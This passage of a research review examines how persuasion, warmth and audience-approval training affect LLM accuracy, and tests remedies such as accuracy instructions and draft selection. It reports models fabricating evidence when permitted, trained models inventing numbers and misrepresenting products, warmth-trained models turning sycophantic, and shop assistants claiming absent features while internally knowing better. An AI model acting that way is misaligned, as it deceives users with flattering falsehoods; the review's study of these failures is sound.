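Prompts that produced more claims tended to be more persuasive. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim per conversation was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion. There were exceptions. In the third experiment, the prompt asking the model to show that other people agree produced almost three times as many claims as "be as persuasive as you can" (12.0 compared with 4.3), but was slightly less persuasive.

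To test the effect of falsehood more directly, the researchers told the large Llama model that it could make up evidence whenever this would be more persuasive than the truth. Compared with the ordinary information prompt, this lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.5 percentage points. It did not make the model more persuasive, and the estimated loss of 0.7 points in persuasiveness could be due to chance.

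This is a weak test because permission to lie barely changed the model's accuracy. About 73% of its claims were still accurate, a drop of 2.5 percentage points. With the information prompt, models in that experiment made about nine claims per conversation, so the drop means roughly one extra false claim in every four or five conversations. Even if false claims were several times as persuasive as true ones, the effect of such a small change would be hard to detect. The result does suggest that permission to lie didn't make this model much more persuasive.

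The researchers also compared all the conditions in each experiment to see whether those with more inaccurate claims were more persuasive when the total number of claims was the same. They found no such pattern in any experiment. In the third experiment, each additional accurate claim per conversation was associated with a 0.31-point increase in persuasion, compared with only 0.01 points for each additional inaccurate claim. Grok-3 may explain part of this difference, since it made the most inaccurate claims but was less persuasive than GPT-4.5. The comparison can't separate the effect of false claims from other differences between models.

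If errors are a by-product of writing persuasively, correcting or removing them should make the text only slightly less persuasive, if at all. A developer or user could then ask for the claims to be checked and still get a persuasive text.

### Newer models

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 with human persuaders, including champion debaters. It did not vary the persuasion strategy in a way that would show its effect on accuracy. In the political conversations, every model was instructed to persuade by providing information. The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and were more persuasive than any human group.

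Even when writing in a persuasive, information-heavy style, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate. Because the study didn't include a different prompt for comparison, it can't show whether the accurate models would have been even more accurate if they hadn't been asked to persuade.

The results again suggest that the number of claims matters more than their truth. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. If only accurate claims persuaded people, the number of accurate claims should have been the better predictor. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also found that accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. In the earlier study's third experiment, by contrast, inaccurate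 claims added almost nothing, but neither study suggests that false claims work better than true ones.

Participants were poor at noticing the errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. An audience's satisfaction with a persuasive text is therefore a poor test of its accuracy.

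Limiting the models to about 55 words per message instead of 294, and to human writing speeds, reduced the number of claims from about 37 to 12. It also made the models less persuasive, so that they did no better than coached debaters. The study doesn't report whether the error rate changed. If it stayed the same, people would have received about a third as many false claims.

In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.6 raised more money for Save the Children than professional fundraisers did. Claude had instructions to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve, which is another request that could lead a model to make up figures. The main results cover donations and participants' ratings, not the accuracy of what Claude said about the charity.

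### Persuasion or the demand for facts?

The loss of accuracy in the first set of experiments may be due more to the demand for facts than to persuasion. In the information prompt, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told the model to focus on "NEW information" and to "cite specific studies and expert opinions". The prompt was therefore a request for content as well as style.

The prompt "Be as persuasive as you can" is much closer to a request for style than the information prompt is. In the third experiment, it produced 4.3 claims per conversation, compared with 21.8 for the information prompt. But the researchers combined the accuracy results for every prompt except the information prompt, so the accuracy of the claims produced by the persuasion prompt alone is unknown.

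The control group had no persuasive conversation, so it also provides no neutral set of claims about the same issues for comparison. A model asked for a balanced briefing full of new facts might have made just as many errors.

The existing experiments tested only persuasive prompts, some calling for few facts and others for many. A better experiment would add informative prompts of both kinds. If accuracy fell only when the prompt called for many facts, the number of facts would be the problem. If persuasive versions were less accurate than informative ones with the same number of claims, then persuasion itself would reduce accuracy.

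In practice, people often ask for persuasion and evidence together, as in "make the strongest case you can, with evidence". A model may also supply many facts without being asked to. Under the other seven prompts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made 9.4 claims per conversation, more than three times as many as the August 2024 version.

The fact checks also covered conversations, whereas many requests are for a single piece of writing. In a conversation, a model may have to answer unexpected objections, which could lead it to make less reliable claims. A one-page article might therefore contain fewer errors, or more if the model tries to answer every objection in advance.

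### Persuasive writing from a fixed source

The political experiments can't show what happens when a user supplies a document and asks for a persuasive version. The document could help the model stay accurate, because the model doesn't have to recall every fact from its training. But it also limits how much evidence the model can use without making something up.

The cherry juice passage, for example, contains only two claims that directly support drinking the juice: the drinkers reported 20 more minutes of sleep, and the juice may improve sleep. A writer who wants a stronger case has to leave out the warnings, strengthen those two claims, or add evidence from elsewhere. The persuasive version in the first section left out the warnings and strengthened the claims.

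Claim precision doesn't measure whether warnings are left out, so a test of persuasive writing from a source needs to count how many of the source's warnings are kept as well as how many claims the source supports.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, used a design that would suit such a test. They gave GPT-4o a table of facts about a person and asked it to predict an outcome, such as whether a student would pass a course, and explain the prediction. Only the final instruction changed between versions, asking for a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The neutral explanation serves as the control.

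The researchers confirmed that the explanations had similar lengths and reading levels, and that the persuasive ones used more persuasive language. The most extreme ones also contained exaggerated and manipulative wording. But claims with exaggerated wording aren't necessarily unsupported, and these checks don't show whether the explanations contradicted the table or added information that wasn't in it.

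The main experiment tested how explanations affected the decisions of 320 people, who saw the table alongside the prediction. Adding an explanation, persuasive or not, did not make their decisions significantly more accurate. But explanations did make people follow the prediction more often, including when it was wrong, even though they had the table in front of them.

An explanation in this setting can also mislead by omission. Suppose the table shows that a student studies very little but is in good health and has highly educated parents. A persuasive explanation of why the student will fail might mention only the study time.

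Wu and colleagues provide more direct evidence that rewriting a text to be persuasive can change its meaning. They tested convincing rewrites of single claims, and annotators judged that about a quarter changed the meaning. The single claims left the model little room to add evidence and few caveats to drop. An advertisement or a fundraising letter based on a longer document would offer more opportunities for both.

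## Experiments that train or steer models for appeal

Most of the experiments described so far changed the request and kept the model the same. Researchers can also keep the request the same and change the model, either by training it on text that an audience liked or by pushing its internal activity toward a style. If the changed model then adds more unsupported content, the wording of the prompt can't be the reason. Training for appeal increased unsupported content in some experiments, most clearly when the audience had no way to check the claims. But one model became more appealing and produced less invented content.

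### Competing for a simulated audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from CNN and Daily Mail articles. Every prompt asked for both appeal and faithfulness to the source. For example, the social media prompt asked for a post "aimed at getting the most likes, while staying faithful to the facts".

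The audience was another language model, GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 characters with short biographies, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up British actor from *Galaxy Quest*. Each character read two messages about the same product, candidate or article, commented on them, and chose one.

El and Zou used two training methods. In the first, a model wrote two messages for each source and then learned to imitate the one that most characters chose. In the second, it also learned to predict the characters' comments. The quantity that the second method minimizes for each source is

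loss = −log p(winning message | source) − Σᵢ log p(comment i | source, both messages)

The first method uses only the first term. Neither term measures whether the winning message agrees with the source, so training reinforces a made-up detail that wins votes just as it would an accurate one.

After training, El and Zou tested the models on 1,024 new sources per task and used GPT-4o to flag problems. They report that deceptive marketing rose 14.0% alongside a 6.3% increase in sales, while disinformation rose 22.3% alongside a 4.9% increase in vote share and 188.6% alongside a 7.5% increase in engagement.

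The gains and harms are measured on different scales. The gains are percentage points above an even split when the trained model competes with its untrained version, so "6.3% more sales" means the audience chose the trained model's pitch 56.3% of the time. The harms are relative increases in rates that were mostly low to begin with. This table gives the rates themselves. "Votes" and "comments" refer to the first and second training methods.

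| Task | Model | Flagged, untrained (%) | Flagged, votes (%) | Flagged, comments (%) | Win rate, votes (%) | Win rate, comments (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 50.1 | 50.5 |
| Sales | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 | 56.3 | 55.9 |
| Elections | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 52.4 | 53.0 |
| Elections | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 | 54.2 | 54.9 |
| Social media | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 55.4 | 57.5 |
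| Social media | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 | 52.8 | 52.4 |

The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is a change from 2.28% to 2.60%, or from about 23 pitches in 1,024 to 27. GPT-4o graded the pitches three times, and the difference comes from only one round. In the other two, it flagged exactly the same share before and after training. The 22.3% rise in election disinformation is a change from about 58 speeches to 71, which could also be chance, although the rate rose for both models under both methods. The 188.6% rise on social media, from about 17 posts to 49, is too large to attribute to chance.

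Two of the three headline comparisons, those for sales and elections, also pair results from different models. In the sales task, the 6.3-point gain came from the Llama model trained on votes, whose rate of deceptive marketing rose by only 5.7%. The 14.0% rise came from the Llama model trained on both votes and comments. In the elections task, the gain came from Llama and the 22.3% rise from Qwen, whose own gain was 2.4 points. The social media figures both came from the same model.

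Qwen trained with comments is the best evidence in the study that training for appeal can cause unsupported content. Llama's posts also became more popular, but its rate of disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, which is the best evidence in the study that training for appeal doesn't have to cause unsupported content.

### What counted as deception

For speeches and posts, "disinformation" meant any number or quantitative claim that was not in the source. This is a narrow test of faithfulness. It caught a post that reported a bombing as "killing 80" when the article gave at least 78 deaths, but it would have missed an invented witness or quotation unless a number came with it. A model could also lower its score by using fewer numbers, which Llama may have learned to do on social media.

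For sales pitches, GPT-4o was asked whether the text would "recommend, instruct, justify, or minimize" conduct that is probably unfair or deceptive under US consumer law. This question only indirectly tests whether a pitch contains a false claim. One trained model described a watch case as "soft and flexible silicone" when the product description did not mention silicone. El and Zou call this clear misrepresentation, but a grader could reasonably answer that the pitch doesn't recommend or justify unfair or deceptive conduct. The low rates for sales may therefore be due as much to the wording of the question as to the accuracy of the pitches.

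Human annotators agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of 20 examples for each of these three tests. Each sample had ten flagged and ten unflagged texts, which is too few to reveal rare false flags. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged one clean pitch in a hundred, a check of ten clean pitches would probably find no errors. But if it flagged only about 2% of all pitches, such errors could account for almost half of the flags.

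### What a simulated audience can't show

El and Zou tested one of the trained models on people. They showed 38 participants pairs of product descriptions, one written by the trained Llama model and one by the untrained model. Participants preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), which is very close to the simulated result. The participants only compared descriptions and did not spend money or receive a product.

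The simulated characters were given only the two messages, without the source, and faced no consequences for their choice. A real customer can return a case that isn't made of the advertised material and leave a bad review, and a real reader may have seen the correct death toll elsewhere. El and Zou accept that real users could penalize fabricated information, which might reduce the harm. GPT-4o-mini may also have favored messages that resembled its own style, whichever character it was playing.

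The results depended on how El and Zou described the audience. They repeated the experiment with characters defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Training again made the messages more popular, but on average it no longer increased election disinformation. On social media, Qwen trained with comments still invented more numbers, while the other three trained models invented slightly fewer than before.

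This second run also gives a sense of how noisy the rates are. The untrained models' rates should have matched in the two runs, since those models had learned from neither audience. But untrained Qwen's disinformation rate on social media was 1.66% in one run and 2.70% in the other. The rate after training with comments was 4.79% both times, which is a 189% increase in one run and a 77% increase in the other.

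El and Zou also did not control for the effects of training itself. Fine-tuning a model on its own output can change it in ways unrelated to what the audience liked. They could have trained another copy on randomly chosen messages or on the losing ones. Without that comparison, it is hard to interpret results like those for Qwen's sales pitches, which hardly gained any popularity from training on votes even though the number flagged rose from about nine to fifteen.

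### Steering summaries from inside the model

Steering changes a model's behavior without retraining it. As a model processes text, it computes lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can estimate which direction in those numbers corresponds to a property such as cheerfulness, then shift the activations in that direction while the model writes. *Beyond Multiple Choice* tests steering on summaries.

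To build a steering vector for sentiment, the researchers wrote pairs of texts with the help of a language model, one positive (x⁺) and one negative (x⁻) on the same topic. They recorded the activations a(x) at one layer of the model for each text and averaged the differences over N = 100 pairs:

s = (1/N) × Σᵢ [a(xᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ⁻)]

While the model writes a summary, the researchers add λs to its activations at that layer. A larger λ steers more strongly, and a negative λ steers toward the opposite property.

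One steered summary was about the airline Finnair. After flight MH17 was lost over Ukraine, Finnair had wrongly denied flying over the country. The unsteered model wrote that the airline had been criticized and had backtracked. When the researchers steered the model toward positive sentiment, it wrote that Finnair "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers".

The researchers counted by hand how often the summaries contradicted the source, using 25 news summaries per setting. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model produced 4 contradictions without steering, 10 when steered toward negative sentiment, and 9 when steered toward positive sentiment. It produced 7 when steered toward complex language and 5 when steered toward simple language. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model produced 1 contradiction without steering, and 3 and 4 when steered for sentiment.

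Their explanation is that sentiment depends on content. A cheerful summary of a grim article needs good news, which the model has to make up if the article has none, whereas a simpler summary needs only simpler words. This matches the difference between requests that wording can satisfy and requests that need material the source may lack. The data fit the explanation but are weak evidence for it, because with 25 summaries per setting, the gap between sentiment and readability could easily be due to chance. The count also covers only contradictions, so it leaves out invented good news that doesn't conflict with the article.

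Another result separates the style from the method used to produce it. The researchers had GPT-5-mini score 250 summaries at each steering strength, from 0 to 1. These are the scores as they pushed harder toward simple language:

| Steering strength (λ) | Simplicity | Faithfulness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
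| 2.0 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.45 |

The summaries were as simple at a strength of 0.5 as at 1.5, but more faithful and far more fluent, so simple language can't explain the loss of faithfulness at 1.5. Pushing the activations too far seems to damage the model's writing in general, including its faithfulness. This may also have caused some of the contradictions in the hand count, which used a strength of 1.5.

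The researchers also tried asking for each property in the prompt, for example by requesting a summary that emphasized positive outcomes. They conclude that prompting preserves quality better than steering, though it gave weaker control in small models. They judged quality by fluency, repetition and similarity to a human-written summary. The hand count did not include prompted summaries, so it is unknown whether they contained fewer unsupported claims than steered ones.

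### Training models to be warm

The best-controlled experiment tested warmth rather than excitement or persuasion. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) instructed GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style while preserving their meaning and factual accuracy. They then trained five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

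The trained models answered questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine without a source text, so the test measures factuality. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the task, and warmth training raised the rate by 7.4 percentage points on average for plain questions. The increase was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. The abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average for plain questions.

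Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations:

- **Damage from fine-tuning.** They trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower.
- **Loss of knowledge.** The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama 8B on the knowledge test.
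- **Shorter answers.** Warm replies were shorter (734 characters on average, compared with 877), but after adjusting for length the increase in errors was still 7.0 points.

They also prompted three unmodified models to be warm, using the same instructions. Accuracy fell here too, but less than it did after training and not as consistently, with losses of up to 14 points when the user stated a false belief. This is one of the few direct comparisons between requesting a style and training for it.

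El and Zou's study lacks a cold control like this one. The control is imperfect, though, because cold replies differed from warm ones in directness as well as feeling, and a direct style may help a model correct people.

The warm replies used for training were themselves rewrites by GPT-4o, and the researchers checked only 50 of them against the originals. Belem and colleagues found that rewriting can change how certain a claim is. If GPT-4o softened some corrections while making them kinder, the models may have learned from those changes rather than from warmth itself.

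A follow-up, *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026), suggests that the choice of training examples matters. Cheung and Yang found that warmth training also made models easier to talk into harmful output, an effect Ibrahim and colleagues had not seen in their own test. To see whether the data or warmth itself was responsible, they built training conversations in which disagreeable users received warm but calming replies. Their experiments concern safety, and nobody seems to have tried the same approach for accuracy.

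### Does preference training reward confident or empty prose?

Commercial chatbots go through a broader kind of training for appeal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. If raters prefer confident claims they cannot check, the model may learn to make such claims.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated shop. "Bullshit" here is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to the truth. A customer asks for a product with a particular feature but can see only the prices. The assistant has a table of product information that may list the feature as present, list it as absent, or not mention it. The experiment therefore tests faithfulness to a source, although the output is sales advice rather than a summary.

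Liang and colleagues compared two Llama models before and after training to maximize customers' immediate satisfaction. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

| What the assistant's table contained | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5 | 97.8 |
| Feature not mentioned | 20.9 | 84.5 |
| Feature absent | 11.8 | 67.9 |

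The second row counts additions to the source and the third counts contradictions of it, and both became the usual response. The older Llama 2 7B changed similarly, to 79.1% and 70.9%. These effects are far larger than any in El and Zou's study, and they don't depend on a subjective judgment of tone, because the researchers set the contents of the table.

Liang and colleagues also examined whether training had made the model worse at reading the table. They put the question about the feature to the model in multiple-choice form and took the probability p that it gave to "yes". They then compared p with what the model told the customer (y = 1 for a claim that the product had the feature, 0 for a claim that it did not):

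Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between p and y|

An index near 0 means the claims closely follow the probabilities, and an index near 1 means they are unrelated. Training raised the index by 0.285. The multiple-choice answers changed much less than the claims did, so the trained model seems to have kept most of its ability to identify the right answer while giving customers a different one, a problem that better reading comprehension would not fix.

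The evidence on empty prose is weaker. An LLM judge looked for empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, true statements arranged to mislead, and claims without evidence. After training, all four became much more common in the shop, by 27 to 58 points. The increases were only about 4 to 10 points on two other sets of questions, one mostly about various products and services and one about politics. Human annotators barely agreed on these labels, with scores between 0.03 and 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement. The rise in vague qualifiers also complicates the idea that preference training simply rewards confidence. When asked which televisions had an OLED display, one trained model gave a hedged but flattering and unsupported answer, saying that two whose display type was not listed "could potentially" deliver "superior picture quality with deeper blacks".

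If the labels are reliable, empty rhetoric had no measurable effect on how well customers chose, while misleading selections of true statements had the worst effect of the four types after training. Similarly, a missing caveat may harm readers of a lively summary much more than florid adjectives do.

### What this suggests about the cause

In the shop experiment and in El and Zou's contests, whoever gave the reward saw the message but not the source, so the model was not penalized for false claims that sounded good. The same was true when Hackenburg and colleagues selected replies for persuasiveness alone, which made an open model slightly less accurate. This suggests that the errors come more from rewarding claims nobody has checked than from training for appeal itself. One could test this by repeating El and Zou's training with an audience that can read the source. If the posts still became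 more popular without containing more invented numbers, developers could train for appeal without losing much accuracy.

Optimizing for approval without checking accuracy should also do the most damage when the source doesn't contain what the audience wants. A shopper wants to hear that the cheapest television has the right screen, whereas a request for plain language can be met whatever the facts are. Llama's social media posts show that a model can sometimes please its audience with fewer unsupported claims.

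This explanation is compatible with the idea that models learn overstatement from journalistic conventions, since raters could reinforce what a model first learned from news stories.

How much of the loss after a style request comes from such training is still unknown. Let U(model, request) be the average number of unsupported claims. The experiments on prompts estimate

U(model, styled) − U(model, neutral)

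El and Zou estimate something else, because all their prompts asked for appeal:

U(trained, styled) − U(untrained, styled)

Nobody has measured the equivalent difference for neutral requests, U(trained, neutral) − U(untrained, neutral), using summaries. If that difference is large, ordinary preference training has already added unsupported claims to the plain summaries that serve as neutral controls. Comparisons with these controls would still isolate the effect of the request, but they would miss the unsupported claims that users get without asking for any style. Peters and Chin-Yee found high rates of overgeneralization in plain summaries, which would fit this but could have other explanations. Measuring all four quantities in one experiment would take little more than running El and Zou's trained and untrained models again with the prompt "Summarize this article".

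## Whether accuracy instructions and checks repair the loss

Telling the model to be accurate is the simplest remedy for unsupported content, but in the largest test, a general warning against inaccuracies made most models' summaries worse. More specific instructions cut the errors they targeted by between a fifth and a half. Choosing among several drafts and training a model for faithfulness can also help, but researchers have rarely measured whether the text keeps the requested style.

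### A warning that backfired

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of abstracts from leading scientific and medical journals and 600 of full medical articles. Two coders marked a text as broad if it showed any of three signs of overgeneralization: a claim about a whole category, the present tense or a recommendation. A third coder, who did not know where the texts came from, checked 100 of them, and agreement was high (0.79 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect).

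The researchers tried three prompts on the abstracts. The first was a plain request for a summary. In the second, they also told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, wording that had improved models' answers in an earlier study. In the third, they told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

The third prompt made broad conclusions more likely than the plain request did. Its coefficient in the statistical analysis was 0.640 (p = 0.020, against a corrected threshold of 0.025), which converts to an odds ratio of

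e^0.640 ≈ 1.90

with a 95% confidence interval from 1.11 to 3.26. An odds ratio of 1.9 is a little less dramatic than "twice as likely". If a plain request produced a broad conclusion half the time, it would raise the rate to 66%.

The results behind this average vary widely between models. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion. The table shows by how many percentage points the rate in the summaries exceeded that 20%.

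| Model | Plain request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 17 | 26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |

With the warning, 87 of DeepSeek's 100 summaries contained a broad conclusion. Only Claude improved, from 31 such summaries to 24, and that change could be due to chance.

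Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the warning may work like an instruction not to think of a pink elephant, which brings the elephant to mind. They did not test this, and the step-by-step prompt is evidence against it as a full explanation, because that prompt raised DeepSeek's rate by 22 points without mentioning inaccuracy. Longer summaries may also explain the increase. A summary counted as broad if it contained at least one broad conclusion, so a prompt that produced longer summaries would raise the rate, and the analysis did not adjust for length.

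The warning made the models less likely to state a conclusion more narrowly than the source does, so it did not simply make them more careless. Across all 200 abstracts, GPT-3.5 Turbo narrowed the conclusions of 9 with the plain request and 2 with the warning, while the number it broadened rose from 23 to 33.

Summaries don't have to broaden the conclusions of the articles they summarize. For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also collected summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain a broad conclusion. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

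### Temperature, and when a broad claim is justified

A model's temperature setting controls how random its word choices are. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7, and they recommend the lower setting for important summaries. But when Belem and colleagues lowered the temperature to 0, certainty distortion rose by 9% to 20%, depending on the model. Both results may be right, since the two teams measured different errors in different models, but they make it doubtful that lowering the temperature works as a general remedy. Many chat apps also don't let users change the setting.

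The rates of broad conclusions also measure departures from the source, whether or not the broader statements are true. For example, one trial found that two doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama's summary called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for such patients. Other trials might justify that statement, but Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether it was warranted.

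Models sometimes draw on such background. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.1 often cited established knowledge or related findings when rating broad scientific claims. It also warns that the published literature underreports null results, which a model may not correct for. Even a well-supported broad claim would be the wrong answer for a reader who asked only what the dulaglutide trial found.

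### Naming the error to avoid

Belem and colleagues tested three short instructions on their scientific findings, adding one at a time to the original prompts:

- keep the source's meaning;
- add nothing made up;
- sound exactly as certain as the source does.

With all three, the share of news-style rewrites that changed the source's certainty fell from 64.3% to 41.9%, averaged over five models. For paraphrases, the share fell from 50.6% to 40.1%.

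News style added 13.7 percentage points to the distortion rate for neutral paraphrases without the instructions, but only 1.8 points with them. The instructions therefore removed most of the distortion that the style added, but left much of the distortion that occurs in any rewriting. Some of the remaining 40% is probably noise, since the judge also reported differences between some texts designed to be equally certain.

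Belem and colleagues did not measure how much the rewrites still read like news, so the instructions' effect on style is unknown. A model can satisfy all three instructions by staying close to the scientists' wording, and the result would be less impressive if the news versions had just become paraphrases.

The three instructions also had different effects. The first two reduced overstatement and understatement in similar proportions, so overstatement remained more common. Only after the researchers added the instruction about certainty did the two become roughly equal. These are the figures for paraphrases:

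| Prompt | Certainty raised (%) | Certainty lowered (%) | Total changed (%) | Raised minus lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.7 | 23.9 | 50.6 | +2.8 |
| With all three instructions | 19.4 | 20.7 | 40.1 | −1.3 |

The last column is close to zero, but two in five paraphrases still changed the source's certainty. Opposite errors can cancel in an average, but they still mislead someone reading a single text. For example, a rewrite of the cherry juice study might state that the juice "improves" sleep and that drinkers "may have" reported upset stomachs. The first claim is too strong and the second too weak, so the average shift might be zero, but the reader would be too confident about the benefit and too doubtful about the side effect. A useful test of a remedy therefore has to count errors in each direction, or compare claims one by one, as well as report the average shift.

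One possible reason these instructions helped when the warning against inaccuracies did not is that the instruction about certainty names the property to keep. A model told only to avoid inaccuracies could still treat a present-tense conclusion as accurate. Peters and Chin-Yee propose a similarly specific fix, in which developers add a hidden instruction to report results in the past tense, but they did not test it. Comparing the two experiments directly is risky, partly because Belem and colleagues tested the instructions only on single sentences, where a model has no room to add further conclusions.

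### Stopping silent corrections

A specific instruction also made models less likely to silently correct errors in their source, such as the essay's claim that Confucius was an American. Li and colleagues told models to use only the knowledge in the given text and not their "interior knowledge", which roughly halved the rate at which GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 replaced a planted error with the true fact in summaries. GPT-4.1's rate fell from over 5% to below 2.5%. Two OpenAI reasoning models also made fewer corrections.

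More knowledgeable models silently corrected their sources more often. GPT-4o did so about twice as often as the smaller GPT-4o mini, and Llama's 8-billion-parameter model about twice as often as its 1-billion-parameter one. All these models are now old, and if the pattern has continued, current models may correct their sources even more often unless someone tells them not to.

A lower rate of correction does not always mean that summaries are more faithful. A summary can also avoid correcting the planted error by leaving it out, but the teacher marking the Confucius essay would still not see the student's mistake. The instruction could also make lively writing harder, because it rules out the background facts that writers use for color. Li and colleagues tested it on plain requests, so they did not measure that effect.

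Instructions to stay faithful have clear limits. Every prompt in Williams's study of trial summaries prohibited outside information, but unsupported claims were still the worst problem. El and Zou's prompts also asked for faithfulness, but one of their models invented more numbers after training. These results are a reason to look at remedies beyond prompt instructions.

### Extracting the claims first

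One option is to separate the facts from the style. A model could first list the ten facts in the cherry juice passage, mark the three warnings, and then write an engaging version from the list. A person or a second model could check the list before the model writes from it, then compare it with the finished text to see which warnings are missing.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether making a list from the source before styling it helps with style requests, so we don't know how much it would improve faithfulness or weaken the style. Some related results are discouraging. Yuan and Zhang found that people rated summaries least faithful when a model had extracted key sentences and then summarized them. The extra step also adds a rewrite, and Belem and colleagues found that overstatement in radiology sentences grew with repeated paraphrasing. Copying the source's exact words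 into the list would avoid that added overstatement, at least until the styling step.

Also, if the source has no patient for a magazine feature, a list won't have one either, so the model might invent Margaret at the second step instead of the first.

### Checking and revising a draft

A model can also review its own work. Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025) tested this in *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, using a task that risks distortion. Llama 3.1 8B summarized what either the left or the right thinks about a topic, based on several opinion articles from that side. Annotators then listed the key points in each summary and checked which ones were in the articles.

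In a method called Self-Refine, the model criticized and revised its own summary three times. The revised summaries covered slightly more of the articles but were no more faithful, with an average of 0.79 unsupported key points compared with 0.77 in the first drafts. Even 18 rounds of revision did not improve an automatic faithfulness score. A debate in which several copies of the model read one another's answers and updated their own did not improve the score either.

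A likely reason is that a model that misses an error while writing will often miss it while reviewing. A separate checker that compares each claim with the source might do better, if it is reliable.

Even a perfect checker makes it tempting to delete unsupported claims. Removing the two unsupported sentences from the vivid cherry juice summary would raise its claim precision from 0.83 to 1.00, but it would also remove its most vivid line, about people sleeping until dawn. Deletion also can't restore a warning that the first draft left out. *ReFeed* (2025) takes a broader approach, training a model to revise a summary using feedback on its faithfulness, completeness and conciseness together. A model that revises styled text would also need a score for style.

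### Choosing among several drafts

A system can also write several drafts and keep the one that a checker scores highest for faithfulness. Hackenburg and colleagues used the same method to select persuasive replies.

In principle, it can work very well. If each draft has a probability q of being fully faithful, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of k drafts is faithful is

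1 − (1 − q)^k

With q = 0.3 and nine drafts, the chance that at least one draft is faithful is 0.96, so a perfect checker would almost always have a faithful draft to choose. But drafts of the same text by the same model tend to share errors. For example, if the style calls for a named patient, all nine drafts may invent one.

In practice, Ri and colleagues saw a small gain. They generated nine summaries for each input and had a larger Qwen model score them for coverage and faithfulness. The table shows the annotators' results and those for a model trained on such choices.

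| Method | Faithfulness | Coverage | Supported key points | Unsupported key points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One draft | 0.642 | 0.347 | 1.34 | 0.77 |
| Best of nine drafts | 0.673 | 0.410 | 1.54 | 0.74 |
| Trained on the choices | 0.724 | 0.437 | 1.72 | 0.62 |

Faithfulness here is the share of a summary's key points that the articles support, much like claim precision. Choosing the best draft raised this share mainly by adding supported points. The number of unsupported points per summary fell only from 0.77 to 0.74, which means little given the standard deviation of about 0.8 between summaries.

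The quality of the checker limits what this method can achieve. Ri and colleagues built 370 summaries with known numbers of wrong key points and tested how often different scoring methods rated the more faithful of two summaries higher. AlignScore did so 77% of the time, and a small Mistral model prompted to grade faithfulness did so only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The Qwen model that chose among the drafts was larger and may have been better, but a weak checker could explain part of the small gain.

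The variety of the drafts matters too. *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization* (2026) tested selection with two automatic factuality scores, FENICE and FIZZ, using one to choose a summary and the other to evaluate the choice. Choosing by FIZZ raised the FENICE score from 45.7 to 64.7 when the drafts came from random sampling, but only from 55.8 to 58.6 when they came from a more systematic search, whose summaries were better to begin with. Overlap with human-written reference summaries hardly changed in either case.

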